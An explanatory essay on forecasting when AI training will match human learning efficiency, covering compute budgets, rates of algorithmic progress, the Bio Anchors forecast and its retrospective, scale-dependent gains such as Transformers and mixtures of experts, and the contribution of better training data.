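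None of these models can do everything an educated adult can, so a projection that starts from one of them gives the date when that model's abilities will require 10^24 FLOP. Forethought avoids this problem by starting from a hypothetical system that automates AI research. It assumes this system requires 10^28 FLOP, which puts the gap to the human budget at four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.

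Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from a model two generations after GPT-4. If training compute grew as much over those two generations as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training the model would take about 10^29 FLOP. The gap to the human budget would then be five orders of magnitude, if each of the model's operations was as useful as one of the brain's.

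Nobody knows how much compute a system with these abilities would need, and both figures are round numbers chosen to make the calculation possible. If the largest training runs grow 3.6-fold a year, which is roughly their recent pace, they will pass 10^28 FLOP a little over two years after Grok 4, around the end of 2027. A run of that size might still not produce a system that can do AI research.

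### Years to parity

The table applies the main measured rates to a system that takes 10^28 FLOP to train. The middle column of results uses the standard human budget, and the columns on either side use the budgets implied by Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed.

| Measured rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Years if the budget is 10^26 (gap of 2) | Years if it is 10^24 (gap of 4) | Years if it is 10^22 (gap of 6) |
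|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months, from retraining image classifiers | 0.23 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Halving every 8 months, close to the rate for pre-training | 0.45 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 3.5× a year, from the length of tasks that models complete | 0.54 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 6× a year, from combined capability scores | 0.78 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 16× a year, median rate of catching up with earlier models | 1.20 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
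| 60× a year, average rate of catching up with earlier models | 1.78 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A hundredfold error in the human budget changes the projected date by nine years at the slowest rate, but by about one year at the fastest. If doing the brain's work required more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, a system trained with 10^28 FLOP would already learn more efficiently than a person.

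The choice of rate affects the projected wait more than the choice of budget does. Going from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens the wait by a factor of eight, while going from the smallest budget to the largest shortens it by a factor of three.

Several estimates support the upper half of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at 3.5 times a year by a different method. It relates a model's training compute to its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The relationship was roughly the same straight line on a logarithmic scale for two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although their developers used different methods.

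At these rates, four orders of magnitude would take six and a half to nine years. The agreement among the three listed figures adds little evidence, because the first and third are the estimates from pre-training and from prices, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

The faster rates are relevant because MIRI included the gains developers make after pre-training, and a comparison with everything a person learns should include them too. Excluding the 60-fold average, which is less robust than the median, rates between 2.8 and 16 times a year all have some support. These rates imply parity three to nine years after the 10^28 system appears.

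All these rates come from a period when people did the research. The projection assumes that the human pace of discovery continues, but Forethought's starting system could do the research itself, so the pace would probably change as soon as the projection begins. In Forethought's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher at an AI company, and each system is as capable as a human researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. Forethought expects software to improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. It assumes a recent halving time of six months, including gains after pre-training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude would take nearly seven years. At eight times that rate, they would take about ten months.

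Ten months is more a lower limit than a forecast, unless the speed-up is larger than the median. This figure assumes that the new pace lasts and that all the gains go toward reducing training compute. The replacement researchers would also have to share a fixed supply of computers for their experiments. Forethought accounts for this shortage in its range, and gives only about a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump.

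### A test on GPT-4

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, long enough ago to test the formula. Its training compute was 1.3 orders of magnitude above 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have matched GPT-4 by the end of 2023, and if it improves 6-fold a year, by late 2024. If the compute required halves every eight months, the predicted date is early 2026, and if it halves every sixteen months, the end of 2028.

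Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, appears to meet the condition. It uses about 3 billion of its parameters per token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. The model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which scored close to the original GPT-4 on general knowledge and higher in mathematics.

This is a thirtyfold fall in about 25 months, or a factor of five a year. The fall was faster if an earlier model reached the same mark unnoticed, as may have happened. The result fits the 6-fold rate better than either of the slower rates. The 60-fold rate would require a model to have matched GPT-4 with 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, and no such model is known. The rate was similar for GPT-2. According to Forethought, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three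 years, or by a factor of 4.6 a year, and did not find a much larger gain over any period.

The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because Qwen3-30B-A3B learned partly from the outputs of larger Qwen models, whose compute the calculation leaves out, and because it can reason at length before answering. The cost of catching up is even harder to establish for closed models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with R1, Epoch AI could only presume that R1's development cost was a fraction of o1's.

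Even if a model matched GPT-4's test scores using no more compute than a human lifetime of learning, that would not show it had learned as efficiently as a person. Benchmarks mostly test what people and models can both do, and the abilities models lack, such as getting better at an unfamiliar job over several months, may take the most compute to learn. If matching GPT-4 with 10^24 FLOP counted as human efficiency, matching it with 10^23 would count as ten times human efficiency, even though the model still could not learn the job.

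### The lifetime anchor in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known attempt to derive a date from quantities like these, and enough time has passed to check several of its inputs. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. As Epoch AI explains, she then projected how more efficient algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend would make that training feasible.

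Cotra's estimates of the required compute varied by many orders of magnitude. The lowest was the lifetime anchor, based on the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, which she gave a weight of only 5 percent. Estimates that scaled up existing neural networks had medians from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The highest estimate was the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, about 10^41 FLOP.

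She raised the median of this anchor by about three orders of magnitude, partly because of the size of the model. For her other estimates, she had assumed that a machine would need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. Larger models also need more data, so a model that uses ten times as many operations per second takes roughly a hundred times as much compute to train, an increase of two orders of magnitude.

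The resulting distribution gave an even chance that a thousand lifetimes of computation would be enough, with a long tail of larger amounts. Cotra then reduced the probability of amounts so small that companies could already have tried them. This left the median for this anchor at about 10^28 FLOP, which Forethought later assumed for its research system.

Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could turn out to be right, but thought both unlikely. A model running at only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s might suffice if it could also learn from tasks that give feedback every few seconds, which would require a design much more efficient than the brain. Or researchers might discover within two to five years how to train a brain-sized model on far less data than the trends implied, but she knew of no plausible way to do this.

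*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* argues that the adjustment should go the other way. It supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. A machine using that algorithm would need about as much data as a person, so the amount of data existing models need would be irrelevant. It also wouldn't matter that no company had already built such a machine, because the algorithm hasn't been discovered yet.

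The article also argues that Cotra counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already converts neurons and synapses into operations on a chip. On hardware that performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, that would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Adding another factor of a thousand because human artefacts are usually worse than their natural counterparts would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense. The article says that the machine should, if anything, need fewer operations than Carlsmith estimated. For example, simulating thirty neurons wired in a loop to produce a rhythm takes many operations, but a programmer can get the same rhythm from one line of code that computes a sine wave.

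The charge of double counting holds for hardware but not for software. Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough with the right software, and Cotra's factor of a thousand allows for researchers having worse software. Under the article's assumption they would have the right software, so the factor should disappear. But it would disappear when somebody made the discovery, and a trend measured on successive neural networks can't be used to predict when that will happen.

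### The rate that Cotra assumed

Cotra's forecast for algorithmic progress started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. She found a similar pace in linear programming, a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources. Commercial programs for solving a standard set of these problems halved their running time on the same hardware every 13 months or so from 1996 to 2017. An older survey of six fields of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

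Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of these figures implied. The figures came from narrow problems with clear measures of success, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had built a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, through improvements in tasks such as image recognition and language, and might require separate advances in each. She used halving times between two and three and a half years, with the longest for the lifetime anchor. She said she had done very little research on this input and that readers might reasonably change it.

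For the lifetime anchor, a halving time of three and a half years would bring 10^28 FLOP down to 10^24 in 46 years, reaching parity in about 2066. Under Cotra's full assumptions, parity would never come, because she also capped the total improvement for this anchor at two orders of magnitude.

Scott Alexander's earlier article *Biological Anchors* reports the overall forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2023, Tom Davidson revised the model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

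Alexander reports Crox's results in his February 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Faster-than-expected algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from faster growth in computation, partly because developers trained their models for longer, which neither forecast allowed for.

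An error in the yearly rate compounds. Over the five years to 2025, progress of 1.3-fold a year would have made training less than four times as efficient, whereas threefold progress a year made it 243 times as efficient.

The halving times of 16 months from Hernandez and Brown and eight months from Erdil and Besiroglu differ mostly because the two pairs measured progress differently. Alexander attributes the difference to Hernandez and Brown's task, arguing that matching AlexNet was easy and that progress is slower on easy tasks than at the frontier. That cannot be the main explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a halving time of under eight months, or about threefold progress a year, even for the easy target of 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

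On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of Cotra's error comes from her choice of source and about 30 percent from her decision to slow that source's rate. Hernandez and Brown's rate is about 1.7 times a year, so she would have been well short of 3.0 times a year even without slowing it.

### The dispute over the verdict

Alexander thinks Cotra got nearly everything right except the rate of algorithmic progress. She correctly predicted that progress would come mainly from more computation and that effective compute would be a useful measure of it. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030. Alexander thinks correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast close to present expectations, and he finds this encouraging for forecasting in general.

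The new date, near 2030, agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but nobody knows when transformative AI will come. So although the comparison with Epoch AI's data shows that Cotra's inputs were wrong, it can't show that her model turns correct inputs into correct dates. Critics of the retrospective add that Cotra's spreadsheet could produce a median near 2030 or near 2050, depending on whose numbers went into it, so a forecaster with a date already in mind could find inputs to support it.

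They also dispute that progress came from the source Cotra expected. Her forecast counted only training compute, but much of the recent improvement came from models that reason at length before they answer, which takes more compute per answer. Alexander acknowledges that the pace changed around 2024 but thinks the change is too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. He may be right about that forecast, but the change matters more in a projection across four orders of magnitude, because a few years of unusually fast gains from reasoning could make the long-run rate look much higher than it is.

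Critics also object to how the forecast combines guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, which is tolerable. But one guess with no basis in fact can ruin the whole calculation. Their example is Cotra's evolutionary estimate, which rests largely on how many nematode worms are alive at once and how much each worm computes. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, and that dropping all but the most plausible one hardly changes the date, but this gives no reason to trust the remaining estimate.

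The projection from a 10^28 FLOP system is open to the same criticism, since nobody has evidence for that starting amount. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a related objection to Bio Anchors. He thought the forecast was overconfident because it used a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range that changed over time. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the one forecasters now consider most likely. A wider range for the rate would have raised that probability, even with the same central estimate.

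### Using more compute instead

Transformative AI could arrive well before machines learn as efficiently as people. A developer can make up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Every person has to learn separately, but a trained model can be copied at little expense, so a single training run that uses thousands of human lifetimes of computation may still be a good investment.

Forecasts of transformative AI, such as Epoch AI's own model, therefore project effective compute. If methods improve by a factor of g a year and training runs grow by a factor of k, a run that needs C_R FLOP with present methods comes within reach of a developer who can now use C_N after

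t = log(C_R / C_N) / log(g × k)

years. The human budget does not appear in this formula.

For example, suppose that a transformative system would need 10^28 FLOP with present methods, and that a developer can use 5 × 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the compute used in training runs grows 3.6-fold, effective compute grows nearly elevenfold a year, and the developer can train the system in about 15 months. The run would then take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,500 human lifetimes of learning. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, it would take more than eight years from the start for the requirement to fall to one lifetime. If training runs didn't grow at all, the developer could still train the system after 2.7 years.

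The best models have improved mainly through larger training runs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among frontier models to training compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's spending since 2018 and the company's own forecasts to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay new capabilities. The date of parity with human learning matters more for who could afford to train such a system. Cotra put the cost of 10^24 FLOP at about $10 million in 2019. At the same price per operation, 10^28 FLOP would cost $100 billion, which only a few companies and governments could afford.

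## Efficiency gains that depend on the scale of training

The formula for the time to parity applies one yearly rate to training runs of every size, although a method may save more compute in a large run than in a small one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the same simplification. Its description gives the example of a technique that reduces training compute by a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters and by a factor of ten for one with 10^15. If many past techniques worked like this, part of the measured rate came from the growth of training runs, and a developer whose budget stayed the same would have seen slower progress.

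### How a gain grows without a new idea

Reducible error is the part of a model's error that more training can remove. Suppose that an old method leaves a reducible error of a × C^(−α) after C FLOP of training, and a new method leaves b × C^(−β). A developer has trained a model on C FLOP with the old method and wants to know how much compute, C′, the new method would need for the same error:

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

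C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The two methods then form parallel lines on a log-log graph of error against compute. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. Such a method may be no better than the old one, or even worse, in a small run.

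If α/β = 0.8, the gain is proportional to C^0.2. It then rises by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, between 10^18 and 10^24 FLOP without any further innovation. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, the gain rises by about a third each year. A researcher who kept comparing the latest models with the old method would record this rise as steady algorithmic progress long after the new method was invented.

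In this formula, C is the compute that the old method uses. The gain grows faster as a function of the new method's compute, C′. In the example, it grows as C′^0.25 and rises 32-fold over the same six orders of magnitude.

The same problem affects the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that better methods add a fixed amount of capability at every level of compute. But better methods might instead increase what a model gains from each further doubling of compute, in which case the amount of compute they save would depend on the scale of training. Testing this requires measuring how capability rose at fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which they left for later work.

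### Taking language models apart

A halving time of about eight months implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual changes behind this gain. The paper has two versions with different totals. The figures here are from the revised version unless labelled as from the first (November 2025).

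They started with ablations, in which a researcher swaps one part of a modern design for an older counterpart and measures how much more compute the model then needs. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Each layer of a Transformer has a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range, and moving that step earlier in the layer gave the biggest saving, a factor of 1.87. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. Several other changes saved less than 20 percent.

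These savings also overlap. Four changes made since the first Transformers would have saved a factor of 3.55 if their separate effects multiplied, but together they saved a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts, so an engineer who judged by that test would overrate the modern engine.

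Gundlach and colleagues found the larger effect when they compared designs at several sizes. Before the Transformer, the usual design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

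The Transformer's line was steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the lines to the larger training runs of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77 times. A Transformer without the four later changes had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those changes reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

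### The balance between size and data

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models and less into more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

If the two rules agree at some budget and the budget then grows a hundredfold, the Chinchilla rule calls for ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. A rule that favours size might call for 25 times as many parameters and only four times as many tokens. Most of the model's remaining error would then come from its lack of data, and the waste would get worse as the budget grew.

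Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the fitted Chinchilla law. The two rules were about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's group tested, and the gain from switching stays below tenfold over much of the range developers now use. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule and then abandoned it, which is uncertain for many models.

Multiplying the gains together gives the totals in the table, all relative to an LSTM trained with the same care.

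| Source of the gain | Revised version, to 2023 | First version, to 2023 | First version, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 2.6× | 2.5× |
| Total | 3,360× | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| Share of the two scale-dependent changes | 88% | 89% | 91% |

Shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, so the first two changes, which multiply to about 1,300-fold, make up 88 percent of the revised total of 3,360. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better ways of splitting text into tokens and better training data could account for about a factor of five, but Gundlach and colleagues left both out because the published estimates are so uncertain.

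### How far the experiments reach

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest run used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The table's figures for 2023 come from extending the fitted lines to about 10^22 FLOP, five orders of magnitude further. Over that range, an error of 0.06 in the exponent of C changes the gain by a factor of two. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that produced the paper, says the first version's figures for 2025 go up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

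The revision changed the result by about that much. Among other things, it extended the LSTM runs from 11 million to 20.5 million parameters, and the Transformer's estimated gain by 2023 fell by half. The share of the total gain due to the two scale-dependent algorithmic changes stayed nearly the same, so the paper's main claim is more robust than its estimates of the total.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings at each size might make the LSTM's line steeper. Earlier studies of other tasks disagree on whether a new architecture changes the slope. One found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech, which supports Gundlach and colleagues.

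In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson describes a similar pattern from his team's work for *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements that help at any scale together increased training efficiency by a factor of 3.5. The Transformer's gain at large scale, as reported in the literature, was a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson estimates that methods that need large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. This is weaker evidence than the scaling runs, because his team tested only one model size and classified the methods partly from published accounts.

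### Progress relative to what

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year. If modern Transformers are twice as efficient as a plainer Transformer at every scale, their efficiency relative to it doesn't grow.

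A forecast that starts from a present-day Transformer needs the rate of progress relative to Transformers, because the LSTM falling further behind as training runs grew would not reduce the compute that a Transformer needs.

### Mixtures of experts

The factor of two in that example is an estimate for mixture-of-experts models. These replace some of the large blocks in a Transformer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The model can then have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't easily test these models at small scale, so they used earlier comparisons to estimate a saving of at most twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger savings, which grew with compute.

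For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models, at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, to compare mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token, with dense models, which use all of them. The compute saving over a dense model rose as a power of compute, and their formula predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is a fair check on the extrapolation because the test used more than ten times the compute of the runs behind the formula.

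Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) that mixtures of experts need 20 times less training compute than dense models of equal quality at 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times less beyond 10^25. They dispute an earlier study's conclusion that dense models overtake mixtures of experts above a certain size, because that study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which left the larger ones increasingly short of data.

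There is good evidence for a saving of several times at 10^22 FLOP, but not for its further growth. If the relative size of the experts is held fixed, Krajewski and colleagues' fitted laws imply that reducible error falls as C^(−0.0645) for mixtures of experts and C^(−0.0632) for dense models. With these exponents, the gain grows by only about 5 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, and a small error in either exponent would cancel even that. The rest of the projected growth must come from elsewhere, such as dividing the experts more finely as models get larger. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents.

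### If compute had stayed fixed

Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how much of the progress would have occurred without larger training runs. With training compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, so the compute required halved about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, and the compute required would have halved about every 13 months. Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take more than 14 years at the slower rate, compared with under 8 at the faster one.

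The 13-month figure is uncertain. One passage in the first version of the paper gives only 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP, which would mean a halving every 22 months over the same eight years. That is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap between LSTMs and Transformers that the same version reports from experiments with less compute, so Forethought's figure seems better.

The estimate also applies only to a budget of 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the human budget. If developers had had 10^24 FLOP in 2017, the Transformer would have immediately given them its full advantage at that scale. Their average progress since then would have been at least as fast as the actual trend, but nearly all of it would have come at the start. Without the Transformer, the first version's total for 2025 is about 25-fold over eight years, or one halving every 21 months. At that pace, closing the gap of four orders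 of magnitude would take 23 years.

But recent progress has been much faster. The compute needed to match GPT-4 fell about thirtyfold in 25 months, whereas one halving every 21 months would have reduced it by a factor of 2.3. The model that matched GPT-4 with so much less compute was also a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction must therefore omit much of what has improved since 2023. It includes only a factor of two for mixtures of experts, and it leaves out better data, training on the outputs of larger models, and everything developers do after pre-training.

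Nobody knows how much those other gains depend on scale. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches models to reason at length, probably works much better in large models. A model must solve some of the problems before the training can reward its successes, and small models tend to stop improving sooner. No published experiment measures how this gain changes with compute, as the LSTM comparison does for pre-training. Some techniques may even lose value with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped with little training compute but did harm with enough of it.

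### A fixed target and a large budget

The target in the forecast of parity is also fixed at the abilities of a system that would take 10^28 FLOP to train with present methods. A new method saves a fixed amount of compute at that level of performance, however large other training runs become. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew each year because developers kept aiming for higher performance. A forecaster who projects that growth onto a fixed target will expect parity too soon.

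However, a target of 10^28 FLOP is high enough for a steeper method to save a lot of compute. Suppose a new method breaks even with present ones at 10^18 FLOP and, as in the earlier example, its error falls with a power of compute that is a quarter larger. It would need 2.5 times less compute to match a present run of 10^20 FLOP, and 100 times less to match one of 10^28 FLOP. The system could then learn the same abilities with 10^26 FLOP, so one discovery would cover half the orders of magnitude between the target and the human budget.

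The human budget is also large enough for the scale-dependent methods already known. It is about a hundred times the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines for 2023. Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million hours on more powerful GPUs. He attributes DeepSeek-V3's strong performance to algorithmic improvements and notes that the most important of them work best at scale.

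Such a method may be hard to recognise in a small experiment, where better tuning of the old method could hide a 2.5-fold saving. The advantage becomes obvious in larger experiments. Forethought observes that even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM, so researchers who had missed the Transformer would soon find it. Larger experiments may reveal other methods in the same way, even if the final aim is to train a system on only 10^24 FLOP.

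The amount of compute this search requires is disputed. Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. Both may be right, since a company could discover a method using much less compute than a frontier run but far more than 10^18 FLOP.

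If compute stopped growing, researchers might also focus more on improving small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have favoured large runs because developers expected their runs to keep growing. If researchers did change focus, a rate of progress calculated by holding compute fixed in past data would be too pessimistic.

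This also matters for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, the same as the usual human budget, and would restrict research on algorithms because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on larger runs, the cap would hold back capabilities for longer than that rate implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Relying on this would still be risky, because a method that scales more steeply could have a large effect even within the cap.

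A constant halving time poorly describes progress that depends on rare discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 contains only one new architecture that improved efficiency more than a hundredfold. One example in eleven years gives almost no basis for estimating when the next will come, particularly if AI systems take over much of the search.

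## How much of the gain comes from better training data

Gundlach and colleagues left better training data out of their reconstruction, but it may account for much of the recent progress. A halving time includes every reduction in training compute, whether it came from models becoming better learners or from developers giving them better data. A comparison with people has to separate the two, because better data can improve a model's results without making it a quicker learner, just as worked answers can raise a student's marks.

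### How better material saves compute

A model needs less training compute if it can reach a given score with fewer tokens or parameters. The simplest way to do this is to filter the training text. If only a quarter of a collection of web pages helps with a certain test, a model trained on that quarter alone could reach the same score with about a quarter of the compute, using the same learning algorithm.

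Developers also pay for material that the web lacks. Published work usually shows a finished product without the steps that led to it, so companies hire experts to record them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Models can also write training data themselves, such as thousands of variations on a mathematical problem with worked solutions. This synthetic data can make a skill that is rare on the web common in training.

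Distillation improves the training data further. In ordinary training, the text provides only the token that came next. In distillation, a larger teacher model provides a probability for every token that could have come next, so the student model learns more from each position in the text, even if its learning algorithm is no better.

### The argument that data dominates

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that few recent changes to the algorithms had a large effect and that better data had a much larger one. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, a family that includes the model that matched GPT-4 with about a thirtieth of the compute. He describes their designs and training setups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 does so much better that a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need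 orders of magnitude more compute to match it. Qwen3 was trained on more text, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

Millidge compares this to giving an exam to two children of equal natural ability, one drilled for it since birth and the other newly arrived from the jungle. The drilled child would do far better, but the other would be better at skills that no exam covers. Like the second child, Llama 2 probably still retains more information about untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. If Millidge is right, a rate of progress based on benchmarks partly measures how closely developers have fitted the training data to the benchmarks.

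He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had around $1 billion in revenue, and he thinks most of that came from large AI developers. He admits he has no detailed evidence for the overall claim.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of pre-training, finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, counting everything developers do to a model. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Better data could explain part of it. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent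 of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

Ho is not sure that better data can explain the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. On the scale built from 38 benchmarks, the rate was almost the same with or without distilled models. But excluding distilled models still leaves some models that learned from synthetic text, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such text may distort their estimates. Ho also notes that models improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little. Better data explains that more easily than methods whose advantage grows with scale.

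Better data probably explains much less of the 8.4-month halving time for pre-training. That figure is based on how well models predict standard collections of text, and Steven Byrnes argues in the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data helps only slightly with this. A model trained on a million mathematics problems may score far higher on a mathematics test without predicting an encyclopedia article much better. Millidge's argument therefore applies mainly to the faster rates, from 6 to 60 times a year, which come from benchmarks.

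### Experiments with old and new data

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this experiment. The experiment combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, in training runs of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. A recipe includes the network's design and training procedure. The measure of success was the combined score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

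At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

The savings from better recipes and better data seem to overlap a good deal, at least when measured in compute. If they were independent, they should multiply to a factor of about 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The article describes the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores.

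The results also show that the value of data depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on an older and much smaller collection of web pages. The Pile's specialized material probably helps little with easy questions in everyday English, though it might help on a test of law or programming.

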